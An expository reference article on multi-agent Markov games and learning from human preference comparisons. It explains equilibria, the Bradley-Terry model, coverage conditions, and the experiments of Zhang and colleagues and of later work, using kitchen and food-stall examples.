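# Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Markov Games

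## Markov games and the places where human feedback can enter

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents who act at the same time in a shared environment. Their actions change the environment, and each agent has its own reward function and tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole game. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) lists competition over natural resources, trade in markets, packet routing and computer games among the model's uses.

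The model usually starts from reward functions written by a designer, but good ones are hard to write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces or supplements them with signals from people. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error on a reward.) Most of that work involves a single learner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first study of learning from preferences with several agents. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) still describe research on the subject as remarkably limited.

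The game model itself dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* introduced it for two players with opposed interests. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game, and credits Shapley with proving that it has an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state. Michael Littman brought the model into reinforcement learning in 1994 under the name "Markov game".

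### The parts of the model

Overcooked, a simplified version of the video game of the same name, is a convenient example. Micah Carroll and colleagues built it to study how people and machines coordinate, and Zhang and colleagues use it as one of their test environments. Two cooks move around a grid small enough that one can block the other. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and deliver the meal. Suppose a person watches the cooks from above and has opinions about what they do.

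A Markov game with a fixed number of steps consists of

$$G = (n,\; S,\; A_1,\dots,A_n,\; P,\; R_1,\dots,R_n,\; s_0,\; H).$$

- $n$ is the number of agents, here two.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state of the kitchen records where each cook stands and faces, what each one holds, and what is in the pot.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A cook has six: four moves, standing still, and interacting with whatever is in front. A joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ has one entry per agent, so two cooks have 36 joint actions.
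- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. It depends on everyone's action: a cook's step to the left fails if the other cook steps into the same square.
- $R_i(s,a)$ is the reward to agent $i$. Overcooked pays both cooks the same 20 points for each soup, but the model also allows different rewards, say for a cook who dislikes walking.
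- $s_0$ is the starting state and $H$ the number of steps.

The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and joint action. Some authors, including Jin and colleagues, let the game run forever and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With one agent ($n=1$), the model is the ordinary Markov decision process of reinforcement learning.

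A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action of agent $i$ in each state (and at each step, where the number of steps is fixed). A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ lists one policy for each agent, and $\pi_{-i}$ is shorthand for everyone's policy except agent $i$'s. The value of a joint policy to agent $i$ is the total reward that agent can expect from it:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_i(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0, \pi\right].$$

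Its superscript is the whole of $\pi$ because a cook's policy has no defined value until the other cook's policy is specified.

### Equilibrium and the Nash gap

With one agent, the goal is to find the policy with the highest value. The same goal works if the two cooks share a reward and a central planner controls both, because the planner faces a Markov decision process whose actions are the 36 action pairs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this reduction fails unnoticed when agents learn separately. It preserves the best achievable value but leaves out how the agents, each choosing half of a joint action, settle on the same one when several are equally good. When the rewards differ, there is no single number to maximise. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* list several candidate goals, including minimax play, Nash and correlated equilibrium,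 Pareto-optimality and social welfare.

The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy is from one:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s_0) - V_i^{\pi}(s_0)\right].$$

Every term is at least zero, and the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. With one agent, the sum is the gap in value between $\pi$ and the best policy. Zhang and colleagues call $\pi$ an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium when the whole sum is at most $\epsilon$, while Jin and colleagues bound each agent's gain by $\epsilon$ separately, which allows a sum of up to $n\epsilon$.

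A simplified kitchen game with invented numbers illustrates the formula. The game has one state and one step, and each cook picks a job. They make soup only if they pick different jobs, and fetching onions requires the shorter walk. Cook A's reward comes first in each cell.

| | B fetches onions | B fetches dishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fetches onions** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A fetches dishes** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

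If both cooks go for onions, each could gain 2 by switching to dishes, so the Nash gap is 4. If they split the jobs, in either direction, the gap is 0. The gap is also 0 when each cook independently chooses onions with probability 0.6, but then they often choose the same job, and each expects only 1.2. The Nash gap therefore can't identify which of these three equilibria a person watching the kitchen would want. The single-agent problem doesn't have this limitation, because all optimal policies have the same value.

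A coarse correlated equilibrium relaxes the requirement that the agents randomise independently. Let $\sigma$ be a joint distribution over play, which the agents can follow by means of a shared random signal. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{\sigma}(s_0) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\sigma_{-i})}(s_0).$$

The agent has to commit to $\pi_i'$ before it sees its recommended action. Suppose a coin flip decides who fetches onions in the small kitchen. Each cook's expected payoff is 2.5. A cook who ignored the coin would expect 1.5 by always fetching onions or 1 by always fetching dishes, so neither cook gains by ignoring it. If each cook flipped a separate coin, they would choose the same job half the time, and each would expect 1.25.

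Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not every coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The weaker concept allows cases where an agent would do better by disobeying an instruction it has already seen. It is therefore better suited to programmed agents that will carry out their part than to people who are free to reconsider.

### Why equilibria are hard to compute

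If the policies of all the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods solve. But its solution changes the problem for the other agents. When cook A learns to fetch onions, cook B's best policy changes, and B's change may then give A a reason to change again. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies are frozen, so it is incorrect in a training run where every agent is learning. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this mutual adjustment, but the adjustment is not guaranteed to converge to one.

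Zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is always the other's loss, are the tractable exception among two-player games. Each agent can look for the policy that does best against the worst opponent, and Shapley's result guarantees that the two calculations give the same value. In general-sum games, the agents' rewards need not be opposed, so this guarantee no longer holds. Jin and colleagues point out that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard even with two players and a single state. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no efficient method is known for the hardest of them. Adding states does not make the finite-horizon problem fundamentally harder, since one can work backwards from the last step and solve a one-step game in each state, but each of those one-step games can already be hard.

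The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, two cooks have 36 joint actions and four have 1,296. Nika and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for a Nash equilibrium from human comparisons. It estimates the Nash gap of every joint policy in the class and returns the policy with the smallest estimate, which is sound in theory but computationally infeasible for all but tiny games.

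Coarse correlated equilibrium helps because, in a one-step game, its conditions are linear in the joint distribution. The Nash conditions multiply probabilities together because they require agents to randomise independently. Simple learning rules can also reach a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every agent learns in a way that leaves it with little regret about not having stuck to one fixed action, the agents' average joint play approaches one. Nika and colleagues use such a rule, Optimistic Hedge, at each step of a backward calculation. Their algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, and the rule adds an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of iterations.

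Coarse correlated equilibria can safely be called easier to compute than Nash equilibria in games with a fixed number of steps, but not in discounted games that run forever if policies must be stationary, meaning they ignore the time step. Jin and colleagues show that computing a stationary Nash equilibrium in these infinite games remains PPAD-hard even if only one agent acts in each state. It follows that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are also hard to compute when agents act simultaneously.

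### What people can tell a learner

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies feedback by six attributes, including how many pieces of behaviour the person judges at once, how long each piece is, and whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe. Five forms of feedback matter most for Markov games.

**Scores.** The watcher presses "good" or "bad", or gives a number, for something a cook has just done. Scores are quick to give, but they come with no standard of comparison, so the person has to stay consistent. They can also be interpreted in different ways, as Kaufmann and colleagues show by contrasting two early methods. TAMER treats a score as an estimate of how good the action is if play continues optimally, while COACH treats it as an estimate of how much better the action is than what the agent currently tends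 to do. A reliably competent cook should keep earning praise under TAMER's interpretation but get scores near zero under COACH's.

**Comparisons.** The watcher sees two recordings and says which is better. People find this easier than rating, and it is less prone to bias and inconsistency, but each answer carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues report that reward models trained on comparisons tend to assign reward to the wrong features of behaviour. Some designs also allow the answer "equally good" or "I can't compare these", and the learner drops pairs that get the second answer.

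**Action advice** tells an agent what to do in a particular situation, such as "Put the onion down now," rather than judging an action afterward. In a game, good advice to one cook usually depends on what the other is about to do.

People can give feedback in language, for example, "The cook on the left keeps standing in front of the pot." Unlike a button press, a sentence can name an agent, a fault and a remedy at once. A person or program then has to turn the sentence into numbers or constraints that a learning algorithm can use.

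In a **demonstration**, the person watching takes the controls and cooks. Demonstrations provide a lot of information, but Kaufmann and colleagues list several problems with inferring rewards from them. Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

For all these forms of feedback, it matters how much behaviour the person judges at once. Judging a whole episode gives the person context, but the learner must then work out which steps earned the judgement. Judgements of single steps are easy to learn from but tedious to give. None of the six attributes records which agent the feedback is about, which is reasonable in a survey of single-agent methods. But if two cooks collide in a kitchen and the person says "bad", the attributes can't record whether the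 feedback is about one cook or both.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To learn rewards from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. Nearly all the work on Markov games takes it from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of all states and joint actions in one run of play, and $R_i(\tau)$ for agent $i$'s return, the total reward it collects along $\tau$. The probability that the label for agent $i$ favours $\tau$ over $\tau'$ is

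$$\Pr(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-[R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau')]\big)}.$$

Suppose cook A's return is 12 in one recording and 11 in the other. The person picks the better recording with probability $1/(1+\exp(-1)) \approx 1/1.37 \approx 0.73$. This probability is 0.5 when the returns are equal and about 0.95 when they differ by 3. Zhang et al. and Nika et al. both use one such comparison label per agent. If the first recording's return is higher by 1 for A and lower by 1 for B, the label favors that recording with probability 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, so the two labels usually favor different recordings.

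The learner looks for the reward functions that make the observed answers most likely. The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, but their scale matters a great deal. If Overcooked's 20 points per soup went straight into the formula, a person comparing two runs one soup apart would be expected to choose wrongly about once in 485 million tries, which is far less often than real people make mistakes. The units of the learned rewards depend on how noisy people's answers are, and need not match the points on the screen. Whether human judgement follows this curve at all is disputed.

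### Feedback channels and entry points

The formula covers only one part of the interaction between a person and a learner. A *feedback channel* consists of what the person observes, the messages they can send, the rule by which they choose one, and what the learner changes in response. The term is this reference's own, since the literature has no settled name for the four together. In the comparison set-up, the person observes two recordings from above, the messages are "first" or "second" for each cook, the rule is Bradley-Terry, and the learner refits the reward functions. Changing any one of the four changes the channel. For example, if a shelf hides the pot from the camera, the same person choosing between the same messages will give labels that mean something else.

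Channels can connect to a Markov game at four points.

| Entry point | What the person supplies | What changes in the model | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from which rewards are learned | Comparisons or scores of recorded play | Estimates stand in for the unknown $R_1,\dots,R_n$ | The watcher compares two recordings, once for each cook |
| A term added to the rewards | Scores, advice or corrections during training | $R_i$ becomes $R_i + F_i$ | "Don't block the pot" becomes a penalty for one cook |
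| A payoff made of comparisons | Comparisons between the play of rival policies | The chance of being preferred replaces reward | Two ways of running the kitchen compete for the watcher's approval |
| A further player | Actions of their own | The game gains an agent whose policy the designer does not control | The watcher picks up a pan |

The first two rows differ in whether the feedback defines the task or only helps an agent with a task already defined, a distinction drawn by Kaufmann and colleagues. Learned rewards define the task, so errors in the labels produce the wrong game. An added term is normally meant to help, but it can also change the task.

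The third row drops the assumption that a reward function lies behind people's answers. Suppose the watcher usually prefers fast cooking to tidy cooking, tidy to quiet, and quiet to fast. No set of returns can fit these preferences, since each style would need a higher return than the next. We can still define a game between two candidate policies, where a policy's payoff is the probability that the person prefers its play to its rival's. If the three preferences are equally strong, mixing the styles in equal parts is an equilibrium. *REBEL* (2024), which presents a reinforcement learning method based on relative rewards, extends its analysis to such general preferences. The target then becomes a Nash equilibrium. Because the learned policy has to do well against every other policy, the method needs broader data (a version of the condition called unilateral coverage). The players in this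 game are the rival policies, so in the kitchen example each "player" is a complete plan for both cooks.

In the fourth row, the person acts, and the other agents can learn from the person's actions. If the person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start, the game is called an assistance game. The entry point and the form of feedback don't determine each other. For example, a shout of "onions!" could be a label on a recording, a bonus during training, or a move in the game.

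Each of these ways of adding people to a Markov game raises three questions. How does the model change, and does it still have equilibria that an algorithm can find? What does the new model assume about whether people see enough, give answers that follow a known curve, and say what they think? What changes when there is more than one agent?

The small kitchen example partly answers that last question. Suppose the cooks have settled on A fetching onions and B fetching dishes, and the watcher then gives A a bonus of 4 for fetching dishes. A now gets at least 4 for fetching dishes, whatever B does, and never more than 3 for fetching onions, so A switches. B's best reply is then to fetch onions, and B's reward rises from 2 to 3, even though the watcher sent B no message.

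## Learning each agent's reward from human comparisons

The dependence between agents also causes problems when nobody gives out bonuses and the learner has to infer each agent's reward from comparisons. To find an equilibrium, the learner must know what each agent would get by acting differently, and recordings of good play contain little information about that. Zhang and colleagues focus on this problem in their work on learning from preferences.

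In their set-up the learner works *offline*, from a fixed dataset and without interacting with the game. Each entry consists of two trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ and a list of labels $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$, where $y_i = 1$ if $\tau$ is better for agent $i$ and $y_i = -1$ if $\tau'$ is. The learner never sees a reward. It assumes that each label $y_i$ follows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to agent $i$'s hidden returns, and it has to return a joint policy close to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the hidden rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe each label as the preference of the corresponding agent. A single annotator could supply all the labels, but would have to judge every pair of trajectories once from each agent's side.

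### From labels to a joint policy

The theory covers *linear* Markov games, in which a known function $\psi$ maps each state and joint action to a list of $d$ numbers, called features. Agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights $\theta_{t,i}$. The transition probabilities are linear in the same features. A plain table of states and joint actions is a special case in which $\psi$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

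The learner first fits each agent's reward separately. With linear rewards, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two recordings' features. In the small kitchen game, suppose 100 labels for cook A compare the split where A fetches onions with the split where A fetches dishes. If 73 favour onions, the fitted difference in A's reward is $\ln(73/27) \approx 1$, which matches the difference between the true payoffs of 3 and 2.

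It then measures how far it can trust the fit. This takes two matrices, because the labels carry the information about rewards while the recordings themselves show how the environment responds:

$$\Sigma^{r} = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau,\tau')} \big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)^{\top},$$

$$\Sigma^{P}_{t} = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau,\tau')} \Big[\psi(s_t,a_t)\psi(s_t,a_t)^{\top} + \psi(s'_t,a'_t)\psi(s'_t,a'_t)^{\top}\Big].$$

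Here $\psi(\tau)$ concatenates the features of all steps of $\tau$, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrices invertible. The reward matrix contains only differences between the two recordings' features. If both recordings open with the same ten moves, those moves cancel, and the label gives no evidence about how good they were. The transition matrix includes every step of both recordings, even the shared ones.

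The uncertainty about a feature vector $x$ is $\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}$. In the tabular case with $\lambda = 1$, the transition uncertainty of a pair of state and joint action is 1 if the pair never occurs in the data and 0.1 if it occurs 99 times.

The last step uses *pessimism*, the standard remedy for thin data in offline learning: assume the worst about whatever the data leave open. For a Nash equilibrium, the worst case is that a joint policy pays little and that breaking away from it pays a lot. So the learner works backwards from the final step and computes a low estimate $\underline{V}_i^{\pi}$ of what agent $i$ gets from $\pi$, along with a high estimate $\overline{V}_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ of what agent $i$ could get from its best reply to the others. It returns

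$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\overline{V}_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_0) - \underline{V}_i^{\pi}(s_0)\right],$$

the joint policy with the smallest pessimistic Nash gap.

The argument for this rule is short. With high probability the pessimistic gap of any joint policy is at least as large as its true gap. The returned policy has a pessimistic gap no larger than that of a true equilibrium $\pi^*$. And since the true gap of $\pi^*$ is zero, its pessimistic gap consists entirely of uncertainty: about play under $\pi^*$, and about play in which one agent departs from $\pi^*$ while the others stick to it. If the data make both small, the returned policy is close to an equilibrium. The proof adds up such a term for every agent, so the guarantee gets weaker as agents join. (The theorem as printed leaves out this factor; the corresponding bound in Nika and colleagues has it.)

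### Three kinds of coverage

Zhang and colleagues sum the two uncertainties along the play of a joint policy:

$$U_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \|\bar\psi_t(s_t,a_t)\|_{(\Sigma^{r})^{-1}} + \sum_{t}\|\psi(s_t,a_t)\|_{(\Sigma^{P}_{t})^{-1}}\right],$$

where $\bar\psi_t$ is the same feature vector moved to the slot for step $t$. A small value means that the dataset $D$ contains plenty of information about $\pi$. Given an equilibrium $\pi^*$, they define coverage by what has to be small:

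- **Single-policy coverage:** $U_D(\pi^*)$. The data cover the equilibrium.
- **Unilateral coverage:** $\max_{i,\pi_i} U_D(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})$. The data also cover every joint policy that one agent can produce by leaving the equilibrium alone.
- **Uniform coverage:** $\max_{\pi} U_D(\pi)$. The data cover everything.

In a one-step game where each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions and the equilibrium is deterministic, unilateral coverage requires data on $1 + n(k-1)$ joint actions, while uniform coverage requires data on all $k^n$. For four cooks with six actions each, that is 21 joint actions instead of 1,296. The reduction is harder to quantify in games with more steps, because one agent's deviation can lead everyone into states that the equilibrium never visits, and the data must cover those states too.

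### Two games that fit the same data

With one agent, single-policy coverage is enough, meaning that the data only need to cover the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao for this. It works because the learner is pessimistic about options the data don't cover. Suppose a food stall with no competitors has only ever sold soup. The learner gives salad the lowest value consistent with the data, so it recommends soup. If soup is better, the recommendation is right. If salad is better, the data didn't cover the optimal policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

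The promise fails with two agents, as a pair of tiny zero-sum games in the appendix to Zhang and colleagues proves. Each game can be pictured as a town where two rival stalls share one crowd of customers and each stall sells either soup or salad. People want soup in the first town and salad in the second. If both stalls sell the same dish, each gets half the crowd. If they sell different dishes, everyone goes to the stall with the popular one. The table gives the first stall's share, in soup town and then in salad town, and the rival gets the rest.

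| | Rival sells soup ($b_1$) | Rival sells salad ($b_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| **First stall sells soup ($a_1$)** | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| **First stall sells salad ($a_2$)** | 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

At equilibrium, both stalls sell soup in soup town and salad in salad town. Suppose every recording comes from a day when the two stalls sold the same dish. These recordings include the equilibrium of either town. But the first stall's share is 0.5 in all of them, so in both towns a label comparing a soup day with a salad day is equally likely to favor either day, and the same is true of the rival's label. The learner therefore can't work out which town it is in, however many of these labels it collects.

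What is the best it can do? Let $p$ be the probability that its policy has the first stall sell soup, and $q$ the same for the rival. In soup town the first stall's best reply is soup, which brings it $0.5q + (1-q) = 1 - q/2$. The rival's best reply is also soup, which leaves the first stall with $p/2$. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the Nash gap is the difference between these two numbers, so

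$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{soup}} = 1 - \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{\text{salad}} = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

The second formula comes from the same calculation with the dishes swapped. The two gaps always add up to 1, so in one of the towns the gap is at least 0.5. Tossing a coin for each stall gives a gap of exactly 0.5 in both towns, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller one.

The data lack a day on which the stalls sell different dishes. Suppose a day when both sell soup is compared with a day when only the rival does. In soup town, the first stall's share is 0.5 on the first day and 0 on the second, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% chance that its label favours the day when both sell soup. In salad town the chance is 38%. With a little over 40 such labels, the majority identifies the right town 95% of the time. Comparing the two kinds of mixed day with each other takes only eleven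 labels, because the shares are then 1 and 0.

That shortcut works only because the game is known to be one of these two towns. In general, to confirm that "both sell soup" is an equilibrium, the learner has to compare it with the outcome where only the first stall switches to salad and the outcome where only the rival does. It can ignore the outcome where both sell salad, because neither stall can cause that by switching alone. This is the simplest case of unilateral coverage. Nika and colleagues call the condition necessary and sufficient for any meaningful guarantee. "Necessary" here means that no weaker condition of this type works for every game, though a particular game may need less, as the two towns show.

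The towns example also shows a flaw in the printed definition of $U_D$. The definition includes uncertainty about the general level of the rewards, but comparisons only provide information about how soup days differ from salad days. For the dataset above, with $\lambda = 1$, $U_D$ stays above 0.7 at either equilibrium, however many labels are collected, although Zhang and colleagues state that it becomes arbitrarily small. Nika and colleagues avoid the problem by asking whether the data cover the *difference* between a policy's features and those of a reference policy. The conclusions about what to record still hold with this correction, because a Nash gap is also a difference and doesn't change when all of an agent's rewards rise by the same amount.

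The condition refers to an equilibrium $\pi^*$ that nobody has found yet, which is a harder problem for anyone collecting data. They need some idea of what $\pi^*$ is to record departures from it on purpose. In games that people already play well, the strategies of skilled players may be a reasonable substitute for $\pi^*$.

The choice of recordings can also determine which equilibrium the learner returns. In the small kitchen, either way of splitting the jobs is an equilibrium. Suppose the recordings show A on onions and B on dishes, along with the two failures that happen when one of them switches. The learner can confirm that this split is stable. The recordings don't include the opposite split, so its pessimistic gap is large and the learner rejects it. Cook A therefore gets the job it prefers, even though no label compared the two splits.

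### The program that Zhang and colleagues ran

The rule with the guarantee requires computing a pessimistic gap for every joint policy, which is infeasible for a game the size of Overcooked. The faster method of Nika and colleagues partly avoids this problem by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution, and it also needs only unilateral coverage. With clean data, their bound on the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

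In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict each agent's reward at each step and a second network to imitate the recorded play. They passed both to a standard algorithm for teams that uses value decomposition, which writes the team's value as a sum of one part per agent.

The reward network needed help. A label depends on the total over a whole recording, so the fit is equally good whether the predicted reward spreads over 400 steps or sits in one of them. Left alone, the network produced rewards in isolated spikes, which are hard to learn from. It could also take shortcuts. Expert teams often open with a fixed routine, and a network that recognises the routine can predict the label without learning anything about what earns reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a smoothing term to the loss:

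$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(y_i\,[\hat r_i(\tau)-\hat r_i(\tau')]\big)\right] + \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\big\|\hat r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big\|^2\right].$$

The first part is the usual fit to the labels, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The second part penalizes sudden jumps between the network's predictions at neighbouring steps, and dividing by the variance prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking all its predictions. This penalty assumes that true rewards change gradually. In Overcooked they don't, because points arrive all at once when a cook delivers a soup, so the weight $\alpha$ was 0.001 in Overcooked and 1 in the other environments.

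The pessimism comes from the imitation network, which estimates the probability $\pi_b(s,a)$ that the recorded players would take joint action $a$ in state $s$. At every step, the team's reward is the sum of the predicted rewards, rescaled to a common spread, plus $\beta \log \pi_b(s,a)$. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action with a probability of 1% lowers the reward by 4.6 points. The program caps the penalty at 10 to keep a large $\beta$ from overwhelming the predicted rewards.

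The program differs from the theorem's rule in its objective as well as its speed. The rule compares a pessimistic estimate of the value of the agents' joint play with an optimistic estimate of what one agent could gain by deviating. The program ignores deviations and maximises the team's total reward while staying close to familiar play. This is sound when agents share a reward, because no agent can improve on the best team policy by leaving it. When their rewards conflict, the program can return a policy that is not an equilibrium. Its reward network also takes only the state and the agent's own action as input, whereas the theory lets an agent's reward depend on every agent's action.

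### What happened in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in four environments. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a target that only the other knows. In Tag, a group of predators chases a faster prey. They froze the prey's policy so that only the predators learned, which makes Tag a team problem like the other three. The fourth environment was Overcooked, with episodes of 400 steps.

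Zhang and colleagues simulated the comparison labels instead of collecting them from people. They computed the true returns, rescaled them, and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in rescaled returns multiplied by 5, so a recording that was better by one standard deviation won its comparison 99.3% of the time. They used 38,400 recordings in each of the first three environments and 960 in Overcooked, with ten times as many pairs as recordings. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need more than a thousand hours to judge the 384,000 pairs for Spread.

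The recordings came from expert teams, half-trained "rookie" teams, teams acting at random, and expert teams with one member replaced by a rookie. The last group supplies the unilateral data. Four datasets of equal size combined these recordings in different proportions. The table gives each mix and the trained agents' score. Higher (or less negative) scores are better, and the plus-or-minus figure shows the variation between runs.

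| Dataset | Expert : one rookie : all rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 ± 0.5 | −18.9 ± 0.6 | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 ± 0.4 | −18.8 ± 0.6 | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 ± 0.5 | −18.8 ± 0.4 | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 ± 0.6 | −29.0 ± 2.9 | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

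In the Overcooked column, where each soup is worth 20 points, the score falls from about twelve soups to less than two without the unilateral recordings, and to almost none when the data contain only experts. A second learning algorithm, adapted from a single-agent method called BCQ, scored nearly the same (239, 215, 50 and 1). A third, adapted from IQL, scored 17 with diversified data and zero with the other datasets.

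The pattern is weaker in Spread and Reference. In Spread, the mix of data hardly matters. In Reference, only the all-expert dataset does poorly, and making a quarter of the data random play is enough to fix it. The pattern reverses in Tag, where the share of expert recordings matters more than variety. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the precise movements that a chase requires.

It is unclear how much of the Overcooked result is due to unilateral coverage. If all recordings come from equally good teams, the labels are close to random and a reward network has nothing to learn from, which would also be true with a single agent. The informative step is from Mix-Expert to Mix-Unilateral, where one quarter of the data changes from expert teams to teams with one rookie. But that quarter is also the only play of middling quality in the dataset. No mix combined expert, rookie and random teams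 without also including teams with one rookie, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one agent departing from good play from the effect of including mediocre play. The result agrees with the theorem but falls well short of confirming it. The published results also don't include a Nash gap, which is the quantity the theorem is about.

Other results in the same paper help show which parts of the program improved performance. With diversified data, the Overcooked score rose from 0 with no penalty for unfamiliar actions to 150 with $\beta = 1$ and 239 with $\beta = 10$. Smoothing helped in Spread and Reference, but without it Tag did slightly better and Overcooked reached a full 240.

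Zhang and colleagues report the mean squared error between predicted and true rewards after rescaling both to unit variance, so two unrelated series would have an error of 2. In Spread, with diversified data, the error was 0.43, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78. In Overcooked it was 2.04, so the step-by-step predictions had essentially no correlation with the true rewards, yet the agents trained on them still cooked twelve soups. They suggest that a network that rewards *cooking* a soup ranks whole episodes almost exactly as one that rewards *serving* it, because serving follows cooking. Such a reward may be enough to train agents that play well, but it should be read with caution as an account of what an agent, or the person labelling for it, cares about.

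The method also lost its advantage over random play as teams grew. In a version of Spread with four agents, it scored −31 per agent, compared with −51 for random play. With seven agents, it scored −25.5, compared with −23.6 for random play.

### Later work and learning during play

*O-MAPL* (2025) keeps the fixed dataset but trains the agents' value functions directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In tests on simulated robots and battles from the video game StarCraft, with labels from hand-written rules or a language model, it did better than existing methods on several tasks. According to the paper, the method is mainly for cooperative problems and needs a large number of comparisons.

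If the learner can play while it learns, it can record the departures missing from its data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an idealised procedure in which each agent has its own teacher. The procedure changes one agent's policy, keeps the others fixed, and asks that agent's teacher to compare the play before and after. If the teacher prefers the new play, the change is kept. When no teacher prefers any further change, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. Because every comparison tests a unilateral departure, the procedure generates the data that the coverage condition requires without anyone needing to know the equilibrium first.

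It is guaranteed to stop only under the strong assumption that an agent's teacher prefers a change exactly when it raises the whole team's return. Each accepted change then raises that return, so the agents can't cycle. For the practical version, Mu and colleagues also assume that one agent's gain always exceeds the combined loss of the others. The two food stalls violate this assumption, as does any zero-sum game, because the gain and the loss are equal.

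The practical version, MAGPIE, updates its reward models at regular intervals rather than testing departures one by one. Each time, it draws 300 pairs of short clips per agent from recent play, collects labels, refits one Bradley-Terry reward model per agent and sums the models into a team reward. It also recalculates the rewards of all stored play so that old experience stays usable. On Spread, on Reference and on a task where one agent names a landmark and another walks to it, MAGPIE came close to a standard algorithm that had the true rewards, with a slightly lower final score on Spread. It did comparably well in a simulated phone factory, where three agents set the speeds of three production stages. The teachers were again programs. For example, the walking agent's teacher scored how directly the agent approached the landmark its partner had named. Writing such a rule already requires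 much of the reward design that comparisons are meant to replace, so these results are better evidence about the learning algorithm than about the effort saved.

Two other recent papers study learning from comparisons in games without treating the players as a team. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) studies players who see only rankings, and measures their external regret, which is how much better they would have done by always playing the best single action. Keeping this regret small leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, so rankings could in principle replace rewards there. The paper also notes that earlier results on online learning from preferences don't carry over to adversarial settings and games. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) studies games in which players choose actions from a continuous range, such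 as prices or speeds.

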